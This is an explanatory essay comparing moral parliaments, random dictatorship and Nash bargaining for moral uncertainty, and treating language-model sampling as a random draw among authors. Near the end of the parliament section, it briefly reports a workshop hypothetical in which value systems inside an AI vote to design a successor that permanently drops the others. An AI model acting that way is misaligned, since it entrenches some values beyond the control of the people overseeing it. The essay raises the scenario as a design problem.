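# Moral parliaments and bargaining compared with drawing one moral outlook at random

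## How sampling from a language model can amount to drawing one moral outlook at random

Moral parliaments, bargaining and random dictatorship are procedures for choosing an action when moral outlooks disagree. A moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or a morality of promises and duties, is a reasonably consistent way of ranking actions as better or worse. Random dictatorship picks one outlook at random and takes the action it ranks first. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly where delegates for each outlook, seated in proportion to its weight, negotiate and vote. Nash bargaining uses a formula to pick one compromise among the outlooks.

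Moral parliaments, bargaining and random draws come from philosophy, voting theory and economics. They bear on language models because developers train these models on text by many people whose morals conflict, and a model can produce a different text each time it runs. If it is asked the same moral question ten times, six answers may read like a utilitarian's and four like those of someone who believes in strict duties. On a simple mathematical picture of the model, each run draws one moral outlook at random, and this is the natural baseline for judging more elaborate procedures.

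### Moral uncertainty and the missing common scale

Philosophers mostly study conflict between moral outlooks within one person. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) follows the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in defining moral uncertainty as uncertainty "about moral or evaluative matters" as opposed to descriptive ones. A doctor may know exactly how a comforting lie would affect her patient's last week and still not know whether telling it is morally permissible. She has some credence in each outlook, which is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the outlook is correct. Each outlook assigns every option a choiceworthiness, which is how good the option is on that outlook's own scale, with negative numbers for bad options.

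The most influential proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. As *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains, it treats credence like probability and choiceworthiness like utility. The doctor multiplies each outlook's number for an option by her credence in that outlook, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ (credence in outlook i) × (choiceworthiness of a on outlook i)

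Suppose she has credence 0.9 in an outlook based on comfort, where the lie scores +1, and credence 0.1 in an outlook of strict duties, where the lie scores −100. The truth scores 0 in both. The lie then totals 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so she tells the truth, even though she thinks the outlook that decides the result is probably false. Dividing the second outlook's scores by 100 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but the lie now totals 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so she tells it.

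So the method needs an exchange rate between the two scales, and neither outlook supplies one. It also lets the outlook with the largest numbers decide. Philosophers call this effect fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* criticises the method for it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a principle of "Proportional Say" for cases where nobody knows how the scales compare. Under this principle, which points towards voting, an outlook's influence should depend only on the credence it has.

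### Drawing one ballot from a hat

Random dictatorship is about the simplest vote that fits the principle. It draws one outlook with probability equal to its weight and selects the option ranked first under that outlook. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977) described it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat and drawing one. The doctor would lie with probability 0.9 and tell the truth with probability 0.1, whether the lie scores −1 or −100 under the duty outlook. The outlooks don't need a common scale, because the procedure doesn't use the sizes of the scores.

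Drawing one outlook at random also gives the same result however outlooks are subdivided. If an outlook of weight 0.4 is split into two variants of weight 0.2 that rank the same option first, that option still gets a 0.4 chance from them. Adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the result either, though it does under some voting rules. One standard way to train language models on human feedback is to have people compare pairs of answers, then fit a single score to each answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in the ideal case, these scores rank answers as the Borda count does, a voting rule that favours the option with the best average record against its rivals.

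Suppose outlooks with a total weight of 0.6 prefer answer A to answer B, and the remaining 0.4 prefer B. A wins under Borda. Now add B′, a paraphrase of B that every outlook considers very slightly worse than B. A averages 0.6 against its two rivals. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against B′, so it averages 0.7 and wins. Drawing one outlook at random gives A a 60% chance both before and after B′ is added.

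Gibbard called a scheme strategy-proof if nobody can ever improve their own prospects by misstating their ranking. Drawing one ballot at random meets this standard. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its top option is selected, so you do best by putting your true favourite first. Expected choiceworthiness is open to manipulation because someone has to write down each moral outlook's numbers, and an advocate can gain influence by exaggerating them. Gibbard proved that with three or more options and no ties in anyone's ranking, any strategy-proof scheme that never selects an option everyone ranks below some other is a random dictatorship, meaning that it draws one ballot with fixed probabilities and selects that ballot's top option. The restriction on ties matters because *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension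 of the rule to rankings with ties keeps both efficiency and strategy-proofness.

Gibbard listed the hat among "unattractive examples" and thought any such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. He also showed that if a strategy-proof scheme must guarantee that no other lottery would please everyone more, it has to be a dictatorship in which the same voter decides every time. A genuine random draw will therefore sometimes give the parties a lottery that they would all exchange for another. This is part of what is wrong with the draw, and it is the only reason negotiation has something to offer.

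### A language model as a mixture of authors

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model to make those probabilities fit what came next in an enormous collection of documents. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

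Good prediction requires some grasp of who is writing. The idea that a model infers this goes back at least to Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, who argued that a model can represent properties of the agent likely to have produced a passage, and that these representations influence the text it goes on to generate. A mixture makes the idea exact. Suppose every document has one author, that author i wrote a share w_i of all documents, and that π_i(x) is the probability that author i writes text x. A perfect predictor then gives x the probability

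p(x) = Σ w_i π_i(x)

The authors are latent, meaning that the documents carry no labels and the model has only the words to go on. What does the predictor do in the middle of a text? By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that token y follows text x is p(xy) divided by p(x), which works out as

p(y | x) = Σ v_i(x) π_i(y | x), where v_i(x) = w_i π_i(x) / Σ_j w_j π_j(x)

By Bayes's rule, the new weight v_i(x) is the probability that author i is writing, given the text so far. Weight shifts toward the authors who were more likely to write x.

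Multiplying these next-token probabilities along a whole text cancels each denominator with the numerator before it, leaving Σ w_i π_i(whole text). This is also the probability of getting the text by drawing one author with probability w_i and letting that author write everything, so nobody could tell from the output which procedure was used. In token-by-token sampling, the random choice of author happens gradually as the text is written, rather than at the start.

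In this version of the doctor's example, the answer could come from either of two authors. The first, with weight 0.6, cares about consequences and opens with "Yes, she may lie" nine times in ten. The second, with weight 0.4, cares about duties and opens that way two times in ten. The chance of that opening is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and after it the first author's weight is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. If the next sentence appeals to the patient's comfort, which the first author would do with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.05, the first author's weight rises to about 0.985, and the text has nearly settled on one outlook.

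The reweighting does all the work here. Suppose a program held the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 for every token instead. In effect it would draw a new author each time, and the speaker could change in the middle of a sentence. To see how bad this gets, make the authors rigid: one always writes "Yes" and then "because it comforts him", the other always "No" and then "because lying is wrong", whatever the first word was. The true mixture produces only those two answers, 60% and 40% of the time. With fixed weights, 48% of answers pair one author's verdict with the other's reason. Over ten such choices in a row, the chance that a single author makes all of them is about 0.6%. (Rules that blend the outlooks' probabilities at each step, the linear and logarithmic pools, come up later as decoding methods.)

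The mixture is random dictatorship in the strict sense only if some further conditions hold. Each author must have one outlook and write what that outlook ranks first, and the program must sample from the model's probabilities without changing them. If it always takes the most likely token, the answer to the doctor's question is "Yes" every time instead of 62% of the time. The prompt also counts as text, so it shifts the authors' weights before the answer begins. The draw is therefore among authors whose documents would plausibly contain such a question, rather than among all authors.

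### How far the picture holds in real models

The reweighting formula has done well in a direct test. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, prompts with up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona. As they added examples, this probability stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off, as Bayes's rule predicts when evidence for one author accumulates. Their fitted formula, which also covered direct interventions on the model's internal activity, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. However, each further example moved the model less than an exact Bayesian calculation would. Each answer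 was also only yes or no, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that a long essay keeps to one voice.

A model may also keep a consistent voice without keeping a consistent moral outlook. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley-style dilemmas. Models told to reason before deciding tended to appeal to duties and rules, while models told to decide first tended to explain their decisions by consequences. A mixture of authors can account for this, since the two prompts differ and may elicit different authors. But then the lottery draws a manner of writing that is only loosely tied to a moral outlook.

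Post-training, the later phase in which developers turn the raw predictor, or base model, into an assistant, changes this picture far more. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as learning to simulate a vast range of characters and post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant. They add that the result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and context still affect which version appears. The practical question is how much variation remains in that distribution.

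Repeated sampling sometimes barely changes a language model's moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) drew 15 answers per dilemma for 200 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly divided among five verdicts). GPT-4.1 scored 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, though DeepSeek V3 reached 0.157. All of these models have since had successors, and the sampling setting itself reduced variety. Still, retelling the same story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts across the four models tested. For the two steadiest models, a user's phrasing affects the verdict more than the random draw does.

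Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions show that post-training narrows the spread of answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three such pairs answer 59 survey questions on economic opinion as members of the public, and compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents. Their error measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of answers that would have to change to match the humans. The base models averaged between 0.25 and 0.27 and the post-trained ones between 0.37 and 0.46. The base models were clearly closer to the human answers, but this doesn't prove that they sample the public well, because giving every answer equal probability scores 0.27. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that diversity falls with size among post-trained models but not among base models.

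Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published every intermediate version. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones on average, and sixteen from the finished models to about 1.8. In the line trained to reason before answering, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate example answers written by two other models. This line lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average over all tasks. However, the measure compares the meaning of whole answers and does not count moral positions. The reasoning model's answers on PRISM still contradicted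 one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence.

Imitation also seems to determine which outlook a model ends up with. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model moved towards supporting immigration when it was fine-tuned instead on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. Later training on human preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets express much the same values.

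When the preference data lean even slightly towards one answer, training can make a model give that answer almost every time. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that the ideal result of the usual training objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales, where β sets how hard training pushes. Suppose two answers have original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second earns 0.1 more reward. Its probability rises to 0.64 at β = 10 and to 0.99 at β = 50. In their experiments, they deliberately trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing the other side on request, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on prompting a model to speak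 for each outlook in turn.

Sampling from a base model is therefore roughly like drawing one moral outlook at random, with some noise. Sampling from a finished assistant is closer to using the same outlook every time, and the choice of training examples determines in advance which outlook that is.

### Three meanings of a weight

So far, "weight" has meant three different things. For the doctor, it was her credence in an outlook, or the degree to which she believed it. In Gibbard's hat, it was a share of a population. In the mixture, it is the share of documents that authors with that outlook wrote.

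The share of people who hold a moral outlook, its share of the texts on a subject and the credence a philosopher gives it can differ widely. For example, 3% of a country's people might believe that killing animals for food is wrong, but produce 20% of the texts that discuss the subject because they care about it and write a lot. A philosopher who has worked through the arguments might give the view a credence of 0.6. Random dictatorship would then let the view decide the matter 3%, 20% or 60% of the time, depending on which number is used as its probability.

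Those figures are invented, but measured gaps between people and models are of a similar size. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 everyday dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Autonomy made up 5.5% of the values people mentioned and 22.3% of those models mentioned. Neither figure is a clean example of a weight, because the people were forum users, who are not a cross-section of humanity, and a finished model's output no longer mirrors its training text. The gap still shows that it is unsafe to infer one figure from the other.

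Telling the model whom to imitate does not make its answers match the population's. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6-sol answered eight questions as each of 640 described people. The share choosing a given answer differed from the real population's by 29 to 36 percentage points on average, depending on the format. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real ones. A simulated person drawn at random is therefore more likely than a real one to hold a stereotypical partisan's views across issues.

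What the weights mean also affects what can justify a scheme. If they are credences, the scheme is a way for one agent to hedge against being wrong, and if they are population shares, it is a way of treating people fairly. Text frequency supports neither argument, since it reflects who writes, how much they write, and what the developers collected. Duplicating a document raises the weight of its author's outlook without adding a person who holds it or a reason to accept it. Credences and population shares therefore have to come from another source, though the model itself can help estimate population shares. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models directly to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.14 on the same measure, much lower than any error from sampling.

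## Delegates who negotiate before a vote decided by chance

Drawing one outlook at random leaves no room for bargaining between outlooks, whatever their weights represent. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched an alternative he was working on with his colleague Toby Ord. In this moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent the outlooks, and you do whatever the delegates decide. In Bostrom's example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 90% in egoism. This person might give part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates can secure the donations by giving up influence on issues that matter less to them.

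Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor and admitted that it left a lot open. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord supplied enough of the rules to work through a case. They imagine 100 seats, one for each percentage point of credence, or more if some credence is a fraction of a percent. Each motion is a single decision with its options. They would have the parliament consider decisions that common sense picks out, with real moral stakes and fairly clear options, rather than every choice of a lifetime at once.

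Before the vote, the delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option per motion. Under proportional chances voting, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Amar (1984) had already proposed electing legislators by drawing a single ballot in each district, so that a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of the seat. Newberry and Ord concede that their final draw is mathematically similar to random dictatorship, but they reject the name because the drawn ballot need not be for the delegate's favourite option. After bargaining, it may be for a compromise, and if all 100 delegates have settled on the same one, it makes no difference whose ballot is drawn. But if the talks fail and every delegate votes for their favourite, proportional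 chances voting is random dictatorship.

### Why a majority would bargain with a minority

Under majority rule, a bloc with 51 of 100 seats has no reason to listen to the other 49. In an example from *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010), six members of a body of ten favour option A, four favour option B, and all ten think option C is almost as good as their favourite. If the majority decides when the ten can't agree, the six block C and get A. If a random ballot decides instead, blocking C exposes the six to a 40% chance of B, which gives them a reason to accept C.

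If everyone scores their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the other side's favourite at 0, the lottery is worth 0.6 on average to the six and 0.4 to the four, so both sides prefer C. A bloc with 95 of 100 seats expects 0.95 from the lottery and gains only from a compromise it values at more than that, so the other five delegates can extract only a small concession.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Say two outlooks have 50 seats each. The first scores A at 10 and B at 1, the second scores A at 1 and B at 10, and both score C at 6. If a point is worth the same on both scales, C has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 6 against 5.5 for A and for B. But if a point on the first scale is worth two on the second, A has 10.5 and C has 9. The delegates don't need to know the exchange rate, because each side compares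 C with the lottery between A and B on its own scale and agrees to C, which scores 6 against the lottery's 5.5.

If both outlooks score C at only 5, maximizing expected choiceworthiness won't select it at any exchange rate. Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments would. But delegates who judge a lottery by its average would reject C, because the lottery gives them an average of 5.5, so only delegates who dislike risk would accept it.

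All of this assumes that delegates keep their promises. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out that a plain random ballot gives voters no incentive to vote for a compromise, however good it is. In the body of ten, everyone might promise to vote for C, which is worth 0.9 to each. If the six secretly vote for A, the draw gives A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.96 to them. If only the four cheat, they get 0.94. If both sides cheat, the six are back at 0.6 and the four at 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept the deal. Someone imagining a parliament can stipulate that deals are binding, but a group of real people or AI delegates needs some way to enforce them.

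### Ballots that make a compromise safe

Heitzig and Simmons solve the problem with two ballots. Each voter names a possible consensus option on the first and a favourite on the second. If all the first ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise a random draw from the second ballots decides. Voters no longer gain by cheating, because a single voter who withholds agreement to C brings back the lottery for all ten, and one of the six who did this would be swapping 0.9 for 0.6. Naming your true favourite on the second ballot is safe for the same reason as in Gibbard's draw from a hat.

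If everyone prefers some option to the lottery, agreement on it is provably stable, even against groups who plan a deviation together, provided that no other option or lottery would suit everyone better. But the voters have to talk to each other first. If three of the ten have left C off their first ballots, none of the three can bring C about alone, and the group is left with a lottery that all ten like less than C.

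Requiring unanimity also lets one member who prefers the lottery force it on the other nine. In another version, each voter states what share of the voters must join before they will support a compromise. Heitzig and Simmons add to their example an option D, which is A plus some compensation in money. The six would settle for D and three of the four would rather settle for C, but the last prefers the lottery to either and holds out for B. The other nine set their thresholds at 90%. A draw of one ballot then gives D with probability 0.6, C with 0.3 and B with 0.1, so the hold-out can't block the compromise for the rest.

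Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino later proposed MaxParC, a rule that makes every approval conditional. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a voter who rates an option 21 approves it if fewer than 21% of voters don't. Once the approvals are settled, one ballot is drawn at random, and the winner is the most widely approved option among those that ballot's voter approves. For example, 100 voters might be split into factions of 50, 30 and 20, each with its own favourite, and the two larger factions might like a compromise almost as much as their favourites. If those 80 voters rate the compromise at 21, it wins with probability 80%, and the third faction's favourite wins with probability 20%. If one of the 80 withdraws approval, 21% of voters don't approve, so the condition fails for the other 79 too, and the chances of the three factions' favourites return to 50%, 30% and 20%.

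They also simulated almost three million group decisions. On a scale from a voter's worst option (0%) to their best (100%), MaxParC averaged 61%, a plain random ballot 57% and plurality voting 67%. In an experiment, 616 people chose between ways of dividing money in groups of five. After eight rounds with each rule, 32% picked MaxParC over plurality voting for the final rounds, and people who were more often in the majority tended to prefer plurality. This is a problem for MaxParC if the weights are shares of a population, because the majority has to accept a rule that reduces its power, but not if they are one person's credences, because she needs nobody else's consent.

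### Kira's dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral outlooks, three of them utilitarian. Under Human Welfare only human welfare counts, under Vertebrate Welfare pigs count too but clams hardly do, and under Animal Welfare all animals count. The fourth outlook, No Pork, strictly forbids eating pork.

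| Outlook | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Welfare | 40 | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | wrong | permissible | permissible |

If Kira follows the outlook she finds most probable, she has the pork pie. But this rule's result depends on how she divides up the outlooks. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism would have to follow egoism if the 90% were split evenly among ten variants of utilitarianism, because each variant would have only 9%. If Kira instead takes the option most likely to be permissible, she has the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. But this rule ignores how wrong it is to have the linguine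 if Animal Welfare is correct.

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires numbers that the example doesn't give, though Newberry and Ord expect it to favour the curry. Suppose the pie gives Kira 2 units of pleasure, the linguine 1 and the curry 0. Suppose also that all three utilitarian outlooks count her pleasure in the same units, and that No Pork is neutral between linguine and curry. Her pleasure then puts the linguine ahead of the curry by 0.8 × 1, from which we subtract 0.1 × the harm to the clams according to Animal Welfare. The curry therefore beats the linguine if that harm is more than 8 units. It beats the pie if the harm to the pig is more than 4 units, even if No Pork is left out.

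Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry too. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie, ten of them also firmly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

Newberry and Ord's rules do not easily produce this verdict. If Kira's pleasure is the only human welfare at stake, the curry is the worst dish according to Human Welfare. Its 40 delegates would prefer any lottery to the certainty of curry, and the other delegates can offer them nothing in return within this one decision. The 30 delegates for Vertebrate Welfare would also lose by moving from linguine to curry and gain nothing in exchange, because the pie keeps its 40% chance either way. Newberry and Ord are right that these objections sound mild, but calling them mild compares the strength of objections across outlooks, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary.

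A deal on the linguine looks easier. If Kira likes it nearly as much as the pie, 90 delegates gain from agreeing on it and only Animal Welfare's ten lose. To get the curry, those ten would have to offer votes on other motions, which is possible only when the delegates have several decisions to make. A delegate could also propose a fourth dish. If the kitchen can make a mushroom risotto that Kira enjoys almost as much as the pie, all four outlooks favour it over the lottery.

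A plain lottery over the four outlooks gives the pie a 40% chance, the linguine at least 30% and the curry at least 10%. The remaining 20% belongs to No Pork, which ranks linguine and curry equally, so the lottery doesn't determine which of the two gets it. A coin toss would make the chances 40% for the pie, 40% for the linguine and 20% for the curry. Kira could also break the tie by drawing a second outlook from the other three. Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare hold 70 of those three outlooks' 80 seats and both rank linguine above curry, so the chances would become 40, 47.5 and 12.5%.

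### Negotiating as if a lottery will decide

A real lottery will sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord keep a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never find out.

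When the delegates agree on a full compromise, the trick makes no difference, because the lottery and the count give the same answer. When no compromise exists, the minority loses the chance that the lottery gave it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has an example in her slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. You are 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. There are only two options and the outlooks rank them in opposite ways, so the delegates have nothing to trade and vote 90 to 10. You would abstain one time in ten under a real lottery, but with the trick you always eat meat. The trick is majority rule in this case, although Newberry and Ord say that it continues to resist the tyranny of the majority. The ten delegates in the minority vote in the false belief that they have a chance of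 winning.

A participant in the LessWrong forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* objected to the parliament's choice in a similar case. Suppose option A is vastly worse than B on one outlook and a tiny bit better on another, which you find slightly more probable. The parliament picks A, which seems terrible. Others replied that delegates could negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or that the agenda could include dummy bills that nobody will carry out. Either would give the first outlook's delegates something to trade. But the verdict on A and B would then depend on which other decisions, real or invented, the delegates have in mind.

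The trick can also let an outlook win that nearly all delegates oppose. Suppose the ten variants of utilitarianism, with nine delegates each, recommend slightly different charities, while egoism's ten delegates vote to keep the money. Utilitarian delegates who believe a lottery will decide the vote have little reason to unite behind one charity, since moving votes between charities leaves egoism's chance at 10%. Egoism then wins with ten votes to each charity's nine. Newberry and Ord list as an advantage of the parliament that counting utilitarianism as one outlook or ten makes no difference, but under the trick this holds only if all ten back the same option.

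Kira has the same problem. Without any deals, No Pork's 20 delegates have no reason to prefer voting for linguine to voting for curry. If they happen to choose curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 each for linguine and curry, and Kira gets the one dish No Pork forbids. Participants in the LessWrong thread suggested approval voting, where a delegate can vote for several options, or rounds of elimination in which the delegates forget the earlier rounds. Approval voting would solve the problem for No Pork, because its delegates could vote for both linguine and curry.

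### Cycles, missing rules and threats

Newberry and Ord regard inconsistency across decisions as a major defect of their proposal. Suppose three outlooks have a third of the seats each. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates vote for A over B, two thirds for B over C, and two thirds for C over A. A person who starts with A and pays a small fee for each swap her parliament approves will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. She ends up with A again after paying three fees.

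Newberry and Ord reply that cycles of this kind are close to unavoidable for any approach that escapes fanaticism. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts, on which every approach either lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, is far too timid, or has such cycles. A participant in the LessWrong thread, who had proved a related result with Ord and MacAskill, pointed out that the cycles arise because delegates decide after the choice is known. Delegates who agreed in advance on a policy for all choices could avoid them. Newberry and Ord accept this but note that a single decision covering a whole life would be too complex to give practical guidance.

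The missing rules are a more basic problem, because the parliament's decision depends on them. Bostrom himself said that he had no rule for setting the agenda, and Greaves calls the model underspecified because it lacks a bargaining and voting procedure. Newberry and Ord show that the rival methods can all be written as parliaments, and the same 100 delegates can choose three different dinners for Kira under different rules. If the largest party decides everything, she has the pork pie. If delegates approve every permissible option and make no deals, she has the linguine. If they score the options honestly on a common scale and the highest total wins, she probably has the curry. Newberry and Ord allow that finding the right rules may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government, but they treat this as a challenge rather than a refutation. Until someone finds those rules, "what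 the parliament would decide" often means what the person imagining the parliament finds reasonable.

Clever delegates can also make threats. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but had no full definition of it. For example, if ordinary options score between 0 and 1 for everyone, ten delegates out of 100 could threaten to vote for something that the other 90 score at −100. The 90 could ignore this under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting, carrying out the threat would lower their expected score by about 10 points, so they would concede almost anything to stop it. The threat works because every vote counts in the lottery, which is also how the lottery protects minorities. Heitzig and Simmons mention that the fallback lottery could leave out options with very little support, to keep dangerous ones from winning. This would stop the smallest groups from making such threats,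 but it would also take away the protection of honest minorities of the same size.

Delegates can also gain by lying about their preferences. One participant in the thread argued that rational delegates would claim extreme preferences on every issue, because giving up a strongly held position gets more in return than giving up a weak one. Another replied that we can decree that delegates in an idealised parliament show their true preferences. Newberry and Ord set strategic voting aside in much the same way. But someone then has to write those preferences down, and that person has as much room to exaggerate as under expected choiceworthiness.

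A coalition might also vote to shut the others out for good. People at two workshops in Boston considered an AI that combines several value systems by vote and is designing its successor. The value systems that the successor would keep can all vote for the design and outvote the ones it would drop. The participants found no voting rule that reliably prevents this. Someone replied in the thread that belief in the lottery helps, since delegates who don't yet know who will propose what have reason to promise not to support such plans. Some might still refuse to promise if they expected to get the first chance to shut others out. Another participant proposed replacing the intelligent delegates with a fixed algorithm that decides which deals each outlook accepts, so that no delegate could threaten, lie or conspire.

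## The Nash bargaining solution with weighted outlooks

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gave a formula for the deal that two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect to reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a weighted version of it to moral outlooks. The formula takes each outlook's weight and scores and returns an option or a lottery over options, without anyone having to imagine delegates talking.

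### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man values every item in points. The pen, for example, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and the ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they make no deal, both keep what they have. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. He gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

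If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total would be 18 instead of 17, but the product would be 56 instead of 60. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter, so it raises the product even though Bill values the ball more.

If all of Jack's numbers are multiplied by ten, the product rises tenfold for every deal, so the same deal wins. A rule that maximised the total would instead give Jack everything except perhaps the pen, which would be worth 10 to either of them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use this property against fanaticism. In their example, a donor thinks a religion is very unlikely to be true, but on that religion saving one soul is astronomically better than saving one life. That factor can decide the donor's choice under expected choiceworthiness, but in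 a product it multiplies every option alike and doesn't change which one wins.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put moral outlooks in the place of Bill and Jack. Outlook i has credence p_i and gives option x the score u_i(x). Its score at the disagreement point, the imagined result of having no deal, is d_i. Among the options that no outlook ranks below the disagreement point, you choose the one that maximises

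Π (u_i(x) − d_i)^(p_i)

The options include every lottery over the basic options. The set of available points is therefore convex on a graph with one outlook's score on each axis, which means that every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. Moral outlooks don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed, and the model's user has to choose the disagreement point d. In the examples below, d is zero on every scale unless stated otherwise.

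The scores come from how an outlook ranks gambles. If its favourite option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, an option scores 0.7 when the outlook ranks it equal to a 70% chance of the favourite and a 30% chance of the worst. Some outlooks have no such scores, such as those whose preferences are circular or that judge a gamble only by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to include them, though expected choiceworthiness can't include them either.

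### Nash's four conditions

Nash didn't defend the product directly. He listed conditions that a fair bargain should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. In the modern form that Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives them, they come to this:

1. Scale invariance: multiplying one party's scores by a positive number doesn't change the deal.
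2. Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
3. Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen deal is still available, the parties still choose it.

The proof starts by rescaling both parties' scores so that the available point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No available point can now have scores that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The set of available points therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge on the line where scores add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require choosing (1, 1). The real set is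 smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is still chosen. By scale invariance, the choice in the original problem is then the point with the largest product of gains.

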